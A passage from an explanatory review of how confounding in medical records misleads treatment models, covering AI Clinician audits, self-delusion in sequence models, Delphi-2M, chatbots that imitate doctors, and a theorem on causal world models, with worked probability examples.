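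Ren and Liao attribute this to patients whose doctors had stopped life support and switched to comfort care. Such patients often have high lactate and falling doses, and the records don't show that the goal of treatment had changed. The AI Clinician's developers had tried to exclude these patients, using a rule based on when vasopressors stopped and when the patient died.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers also trained the two models differently, so the experiment can't show that past treatment caused the difference. Changing lactate alone may create patients unlike any in the records. Because the audit treats the guideline as the right answer, it would penalise a model whose recommendations were better than the guideline's.

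*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) proposes combining several datasets to correct for unrecorded causes. The method needs extra variables that carry information about those causes. The evidence for it comes from mathematical proofs and numerical experiments.

### Treating one's own action as evidence

A sequence model generates text or records one item at a time, predicting each item from the ones before it. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that such a model can go wrong when it chooses actions. In its training data, an expert's action is evidence of what the expert knew, and the model may wrongly treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence.

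Suppose half of a group of patients have illness A and half have illness B, and the records do not include the diagnosis. Doctors know which illness each patient has from examining them, and choose the right drug 95% of the time. The right drug works for 90% of patients and the wrong one for 20%.

A model that can't examine the patient picks drug A. Among past patients who received drug A, 95% had illness A, so the model now behaves as if this patient were 95% likely to have it. The true chance is still 50%, because the model chose the drug without information about which illness the patient has.

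Now the drug fails. The correct chance of illness A is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 11%,

so the patient should switch to drug B. The model starts from 95% instead and arrives at

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 70%.

The model treats its own choice of drug as evidence about the patient, so it continues with the wrong drug. The same inference would have been correct for someone reading a record of a doctor's choice. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's actions as interventions, which affect what happens next but are not evidence about what was already true.

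### Models trained on health records

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko et al., 2025) introduces Delphi-2M, a sequence model that forecasts people's future illnesses. Shmatko and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, sex and a few facts such as smoking, and it can generate possible future histories.

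When the model generates a history, it uses the diagnoses it has already generated to predict later ones. This is legitimate for a forecast, because the simulated future includes doctors who respond to each diagnosis as they usually do. But if someone deletes a diagnosis or changes a habit in the input, the new forecast is not a reliable estimate of the effect of preventing that disease or changing that habit. Shmatko and colleagues caution against interpreting the model's predictions causally.

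Delphi-2M doesn't recommend treatment, but a recommendation rule built on its forecasts could repeat the asthma mistake for any of the diseases it covers.

### What a language model imitates

Language models can recommend treatment in plain words, and patients already ask them to. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, separates two goals that such advice can confuse. One is to find the policy π that gives patients the best results:

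π* = argmax E_π[U(T, X)].

U is how good the result is for a patient with characteristics X who receives treatment T. The average must describe what happens when the policy sets the treatment. The other goal is to imitate the existing policy π₀:

π̂ = argmin KL(π, π₀),

where KL measures how far apart two policies are. This formula contains no patient outcomes. If doctors prescribed statins by looking only at cholesterol, a perfect imitator would do the same, whether or not it prevented heart attacks.

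Developers also train chatbots to give answers that users like, but a satisfied user may still receive the wrong treatment. Weisenthal cites evidence that a model's medical recommendations can change depending on whether the question is written from a clinician's or an insurance agent's perspective. Developers can improve a chatbot by experimenting with its answers, but learning which treatment works best would require experimenting on patients.

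The distinction is sound, but it concerns what a model's training rewards, and the model's advice can still be good. Text can include what a table of records lacks, such as the results of randomised trials, explanations of how drugs work and warnings about confounding. A chatbot that repeats a guideline based on trials passes on what those trials found about cause and effect. Medical notes may also explain why a doctor chose a treatment, although Weisenthal points out that some notes explain this much more fully than others.

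The asthma example is in the text that language models are trained on. A model that explains why asthma looked protective may be repeating a famous example, so its answer is little evidence that it would detect a new confounded pattern.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 expert reviews. Unlike the experts, all the models showed too little scepticism towards low-quality findings. This gives some reason for caution, though today's models are considerably stronger and findings can be low-quality for reasons other than confounding. Researchers could test for confounding more directly by inventing a disease, simulating records in which effective care makes a high-risk group look safe, and asking a model whether to withdraw that care.

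Researchers have also begun to build language models into treatment policies, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026). "Offline" means the estimates of value come from past data. If those data omit how sick patients were, the score for each option could be misleading even if the language model can reason correctly about confounding.

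### When good performance requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The model need only be approximate if the decisions are nearly optimal, but must be exact if they are optimal.

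The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. Someone sets a barometer to "fair" by hand and, with probability q, also makes it rain for certain. The agent knows about both changes. If p is the chance of rain with the barometer set by hand, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. An agent that starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.2 must be acting as if

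0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5,

which gives p = 37.5%.

Suppose it rains on only 10% of days when the barometer shows "fair" by itself. An agent that relied on this association would not take the umbrella until q reached 0.44, and would often get wet. To perform well under the change, an agent must therefore know that moving the needle doesn't affect the weather. Repeating the procedure with other changes reveals the rest of the causal model.

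The main theorem covers decisions that don't change the conditions their results depend on. Carrying an umbrella, for example, doesn't change the weather. Treatment is different because its purpose is to change the outcome. The theorem also assumes an agent that already performs well under many changes, and does not show that training on more records will produce one.

A system trained under one policy may have no data on the policy change that matters. In the invented hospital, which never sent asthma patients home, a model can make perfect predictions without learning how much risk those patients would face at home. A language model is trained on text about many hospitals and ways of treating patients, which may help it with unfamiliar policies, but the theorem applies only if its decisions are good under those policies.
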